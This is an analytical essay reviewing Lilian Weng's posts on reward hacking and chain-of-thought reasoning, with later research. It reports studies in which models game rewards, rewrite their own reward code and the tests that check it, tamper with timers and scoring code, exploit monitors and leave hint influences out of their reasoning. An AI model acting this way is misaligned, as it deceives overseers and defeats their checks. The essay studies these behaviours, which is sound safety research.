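Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, asked whether a model that learns mild hacks will go on to serious ones. As Weng describes it, they took a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 trained only to be helpful and put it through increasingly serious environments:

1. The model gets a reward for giving answers that match the user's political views.
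2. It reads the user's poetry from a file and can score well by overpraising it.
3. It has to complete a checklist, and can get a high reward by marking every item as done.
4. It only has to report how many training episodes have passed, but the folder it looks in contains a mock copy of its own training code. It can rewrite the function that computes its reward, and also the test that checks for such changes.

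At each stage, the researchers sampled many answers and fine-tuned the model on those with the highest reward. Training on the earlier environments made hacking more likely in later ones. In some cases the model rewrote its reward function without any training on that step.

Even after the whole curriculum, the model rewrote its reward and avoided detection less than once in 1,000 attempts. A rate just under that would still mean almost a thousand cases in a million episodes. Fine-tuning the model on honest behavior in the first two environments made tampering less likely.

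The environments were built to be hacked, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would lead to tampering. Wen and colleagues therefore classify the experiment as intended misbehavior and contrast it with their own work. Chandna and colleagues think Wen and colleagues' experiment belongs in the same category.

### The missing mitigations

Weng complains that most research had defined reward hacking or shown that it exists, and that practical mitigations were scarce, especially for language models. The three kinds of mitigation she reviews support her complaint.

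One approach is to change the training algorithm. Most of the methods she lists come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, including capping the reward and planting weaknesses that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. She also describes decoupled approval, a 2020 proposal in which a person gives feedback on an action sampled separately from the one the agent takes, so the agent's action can't corrupt its own feedback.

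Developers can also try to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested several such detectors, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, where 50% is chance. The remaining approach is to analyze the preference data, which can reveal problems but doesn't fix them. In a study Weng cites, the reward model disagreed with the human choice on more than a quarter of pairs.

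The complaint was largely fair, though Weng could have drawn more on the work she had just summarized. Gao and colleagues had offered practical advice by showing that larger reward models, more comparisons and stopping earlier all help.

She hoped to cover mitigation in a dedicated post "soon", but it had not appeared by July 2026, when she returned to the blog with a post on harness engineering. AINews' *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026) remarked that her research recaps had become especially rare since she co-founded a company, which probably explains why the mitigation post had not appeared.

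Other researchers have done some of the work on mitigations. Liu, Xiong and colleagues, in *RRM*, train reward models to separate what suits the prompt from features such as length, formatting and emojis, which could make a response preferred on any prompt. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposes balancing the proxy reward against staying close to a reference behavior, and reports better results than existing methods. *One Bias After Another* offers an easy correction to a trained reward model, but only for the simpler biases. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, surveys the mitigations available by September 2026.

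None of this solves reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* compared several interventions during training and found that models sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch them. Pan and colleagues had warned in 2022 that once a detector influences training, the model also optimizes against it.

### Did hacking block autonomous use?

Weng predicted that reward hacking would probably be one of the main obstacles to deploying more autonomous models. The wiki article *Reward Hacking* reports that in June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, found some form of reward hacking in 1–2% of all task attempts by OpenAI's o3. The model rewrote timers and modified scoring code, and on one research task it eventually hacked in every run. METR's count thus includes tampering, as Weng's definition does. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier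 LLMs* points out that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, which fits what Pan and colleagues found in their simulators.

But o3 was already on the market when METR published those figures. Weng was right that reward hacking would become a serious practical problem, but companies have released the models anyway, so her view that it would hold back deployment has so far been mostly wrong.

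Reward hacking may also lead to worse behavior elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first trained a model on ordinary text mixed with 1% invented papers and blog posts describing hacks that worked in Anthropic's own training environments, such as exiting a test program with the code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in those environments. Once it had learned to hack, it also did worse on tests for broader misalignment, such as whether it would sabotage safety research.

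Hu, Wright and colleagues had found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training on documents that only discuss hacking can increase or decrease how much a model hacks. But the invented documents alone are unlikely to explain MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. When they tested their model before reinforcement learning began, it hacked less than 1% of the time and was not significantly more misaligned than the original.

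It is less clear whether the effect generalizes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of it outside Anthropic. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* describes a model that hacked but showed no misalignment on a subset of Anthropic's tests. Hacking can evidently spread into other bad behavior, but it doesn't always. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but the wider misalignment mostly did not develop.

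By August 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) said reward hacking had become much worse and more sophisticated with scale, citing as an example the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an investigation that month, METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how their evaluation was scored.

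## The May 2025 post on thinking time and chain of thought

Most of Weng's post "Why We Think" is about why writing a chain of thought improves a model's answers. It also discusses how far developers can trust that text, which they can read to catch a model hacking its reward.

### Three reasons to expect a benefit

Weng first compares language models to people. Few people can multiply 12,345 by 56,789 at a glance, but most can with time and paper. She links this to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The analogy is a reason to try giving a model more time to think, but not much evidence that doing so helps, since a model may not work the way a person does.

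Her next reason is that thinking lets a model do more computation before it answers. A standard language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore performs about 14 billion operations per token, and 1,000 tokens of thinking add about 14 trillion. The model can also write more when the problem is harder.

The Lil'Log post's formula for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, divides by the fraction of parameters that are active when it should multiply. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lists the sparse model DeepSeek-R1 at 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. Dividing gives about 24 trillion, over 300 times too many. This must be a slip, because sparse models are meant to save computation.

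Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, which gave it more computation but no reasoning to build on, and accuracy did not improve. Weng reports this result much later in the post without relating it to her second reason.

The third reason treats the chain of thought as a hidden variable. If x is the question, y the answer and z a chain of thought, then

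P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. Suppose a model takes a sound approach 60% of the time and then gets the right answer 90% of the time. Otherwise it takes a careless approach and is right 20% of the time. Its overall chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Training can raise that figure by making sound chains more likely. A developer can also leave the model alone, sample many chains and take the most common answer, which will nearly always be the right one here because it has a 62% share. This is the most useful of the three reasons, since it explains why several of the methods in the post work.

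### Many attempts or repeated revision

Taking a vote among independent attempts is a form of parallel sampling. The developer can also have a scoring model pick the best attempt, or score unfinished attempts and extend only the promising ones. In sequential revision, the model reads its previous answer and tries to improve it. Weng notes that parallel sampling is simpler but depends on the model being able to reach the correct answer in a single attempt. Revision can build on earlier work, but it is slower and can make a correct answer wrong.

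That last risk is substantial. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, fine-tuned a model to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. With a naive approach, it still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. They therefore chose the best answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last. Models without such training do worse. Weng cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback.

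Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the model solved them. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt is usually close. A mixture of fresh attempts and revisions worked better on hard problems, presumably because the first approach may be hopeless. By matching the mixture to the difficulty, they could beat best-of-n sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 64 samples instead of 256.

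Weng reports the finding about difficulty but not its main limitation. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples to find out how hard each problem was, and they left the compute this took out of the comparison. A developer would need a way to judge difficulty with far less compute to save any overall.

### Training a model to reason

The post's main example of training is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes four stages:

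1. The developers fine-tune a base model on thousands of long chains of thought, so that its reasoning is readable.
2. They train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It gets a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. A further reward depends on the share of the reasoning that is in the intended language.
3. They sample from this model, keep correct solutions, and fine-tune the base model again. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the mixture as 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 others, such as writing tasks.
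4. They run reinforcement learning again on both kinds of task, adding reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the reinforcement learning stages, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and the rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

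DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the base model without the first fine-tuning stage. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to go back over its own mistakes without being shown examples of this. But its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used the extra stages for the released model.

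Weng deserves credit for including DeepSeek's failures. The company tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether it was correct, and the reward was easier to hack. It also tried the kind of tree search that works in chess, but a text has far too many possible continuations to search. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that even in the fourth stage, the developers used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

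An earlier method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), gets a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem, and the developers fine-tune it on the chains that led to correct answers. For problems it got wrong, they show it the correct answer and have it write a chain that leads to it. This step, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, lets the model learn from problems it can't yet solve.

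Weng explains why this is close to reinforcement learning. Let the reward be 1 if the model's answer ŷ is correct and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise the expected reward, is

∇J = E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log P(z, ŷ | x) ]

Wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient, and right answers contribute the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning on text the model wrote itself. STaR only approximates this gradient, partly because the model had seen the answer when it wrote the rationalized chains. STaR drops wrong answers, whereas DeepSeek's algorithm makes them less likely.

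Both methods can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Weng mentions that STaR found this happened more often with more random sampling, and that fine-tuning on such chains can make the model generalize worse.

### When thinking can replace a larger model

A company with a fixed budget can train a larger model, or train a smaller one and let it think longer. Snell and colleagues compared a small model given extra thinking time with one about 14 times larger that answered once. The larger model costs more to train and also more to run, so how much thinking the small one can afford for the same total depends on use. Let R be the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it saw in pretraining. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the small one can spend

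M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its usual computation on each answer. With M = 14, the three values of R they tested give:

| R | Computation per answer, relative to one ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

At low R, thinking time usually worked better than the larger model on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on hard ones. At high R, it still worked better on easy problems, but the larger model did better on harder ones. Extra thinking helped little on the hardest problems at any budget.

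Weng writes that test-time compute is "only preferable" when the model will generate far fewer tokens than it was pretrained on. That is too strong, because it leaves out easy problems, which may be most of what a commercial model handles. Her broader conclusion, that thinking time can't make up for a weak base model, is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nearly reverses the result of Snell and colleagues, crediting them with showing that thinking time can beat a larger model on hard reasoning tasks.

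The comparison also gave the larger model no thinking time. Large models now think at length too, so the choice between a larger model and more thinking time is less stark than it looked in 2024.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled thinking time with a simple method they call budget forcing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. To cut the model's thinking short, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning. To prolong it, they removed that marker when the model produced it and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the added "Wait" it recounted and found three.

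Weng reports a clear positive correlation between thinking time and accuracy. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, budget forcing raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, raising the number of correct answers from eight to 15. The gains from budget forcing flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

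She is surprised that another way of controlling length had the opposite effect. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept sampling until an answer fit a given length, longer chains were less accurate. But a model probably writes most when it has got stuck or made a mistake, so selecting long chains would also select attempts that were going badly, whereas lengthening a given attempt would not.

Weng also covers models that do extra computation without writing more readable text, which she calls thinking in continuous space. Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers a variable number of times before producing a token. Another approach inserts meaningless "pause" tokens that give the model more steps. Weng says these tokens help mainly when they were included in pretraining, which may be why Lanham and colleagues'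 dots had no effect. These methods have a safety drawback because they leave developers no reasoning to read.

### Whether the text can be trusted

Even when there is text, it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what determined the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model by cutting its reasoning short and checking whether it still gave the same answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Evidently the model needed its reasoning for algebra but mostly had its answer already on the science questions.

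Lanham and colleagues also checked whether a model could be hiding information in its choice of words. Another model, which hadn't seen the question, paraphrased the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but destroys any code in the wording, so the benefit probably comes from the meaning. Lanham and colleagues count the test as evidence against hidden encoding. Weng reverses the result when she concludes that the gains "do not rely on human-readable reasoning".

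Weng also seems to report a second result backwards. Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model depends on its reasoning by checking how often it gave the same answer without that reasoning. On addition problems, larger models gave the same answer more often, so they depended on the reasoning less, but Weng writes that dependence increases with size. A reader would conclude that the chain of thought becomes more informative as models grow, but these experiments mostly suggest the opposite.

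Other researchers test faithfulness by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", and looking at the cases where the model switches to D. A faithful chain of thought should mention the professor's influence. Weng stresses that reasoning models do this much more reliably than non-reasoning models, and illustrates the point with a chart from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The paper's title instead emphasizes that reasoning models sometimes fail to do this.

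A separate study that she cites, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), shows how both can be right. R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. But it acknowledged the influence only 25% of the time when a black square marked the suggested answer, and 6% when the researchers inserted an answer as if the model had given it and asked it to reconsider. When the user asked "Are you sure?", no model's rate was much above zero. R1 is a big improvement on the non-reasoning model, but someone relying on its reasoning would still miss most of these influences.

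Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with several kinds of hint, and the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with R1 at 74.8%. The number of parameters explained very little of the difference. The figures are also inexact, because two ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. By a rougher keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time but the final answer only about 28.6%, so people who see only the answer learn much less.

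Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint can be incomplete but still faithful. For one model, the chance that at least one chain mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% within 16 attempts, though more sampling made little difference for hints that didn't involve a person's opinion. They also found that a chain that doesn't mention the hint can still carry some of its influence to the answer. They are right that an omission alone doesn't prove the stated reasoning false, but it is nearly as bad as a falsehood for a developer monitoring a model, who normally sees only one chain. If the attempts were independent, a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each would be enough to reach about 89% over 16 attempts.

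### Rewards on the chain of thought

Weng suspects that reasoning models are more faithful because developers reward them for correct answers, while ordinary RLHF rewards text that people like. Chua and Evans found some support for this when they used GPT-4o as a reward model, and it preferred chains of thought that hid the hint's influence to ones that disclosed it. This evidence is indirect because they couldn't test the reward models that companies had used in training.

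Weng advises developers to be very cautious about rewarding the chain of thought directly, or to avoid it altogether, because a model can learn to write text that scores well without reasoning or behaving any better. Her example is an experiment by Yeo and colleagues, who rewarded correct short chains more than correct long ones and penalized wrong short chains more than wrong long ones. They wanted the model to be brief unless a problem needed more reasoning. On hard questions, the model instead learned to repeat itself without trying to solve the problem, because a longer wrong answer received a smaller penalty. They then had to add a penalty for repetition.

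R1 doesn't fit the contrast between the two kinds of training as neatly as Weng implies. Her summary of the recipe omits the language reward, which applies directly to the chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The harmlessness reward model also evaluates the reasoning, while the helpfulness one evaluates only the final summary. Training could therefore have discouraged unsafe-looking reasoning that a safety team would want to see. Weng's advice is sensible, but a developer who followed it strictly would have to accept less readable chains.

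### Six questions for later research

Weng ends by calling for work on six questions:

1. How can training encourage readable, faithful reasoning without reward hacking?
2. How should researchers define reward hacking, and can they catch it without human help or endless patches?
3. How can a model learn to correct itself when nobody has the right answer?
4. How can reinforcement learning work for tasks that are hard to grade, such as creative writing or coaching?
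5. How can developers put the gains from long thinking back into a model that thinks less?
6. How can thinking time adapt to the difficulty of the problem?

Later work on faithfulness has made her hope for answer-only rewards look too optimistic. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the objection in its title. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models often go on writing long after they have settled on one. That fits what Lanham and colleagues saw on science questions in 2023. It also suggests that a chain of thought is most useful to a monitor on hard tasks, where a model can't easily do without it.

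A model that keeps reasoning after it has settled on an answer also wastes computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this overthinking and warns that the extra steps sometimes introduce errors. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) treats how to divide thinking time as a constrained optimization problem. Training a model to stop sooner usually means tying its reward to the length of its reasoning, which is what went wrong for Yeo and colleagues. A developer can instead impose an external limit, as budget forcing does, but then needs to know in advance how hard the question is.
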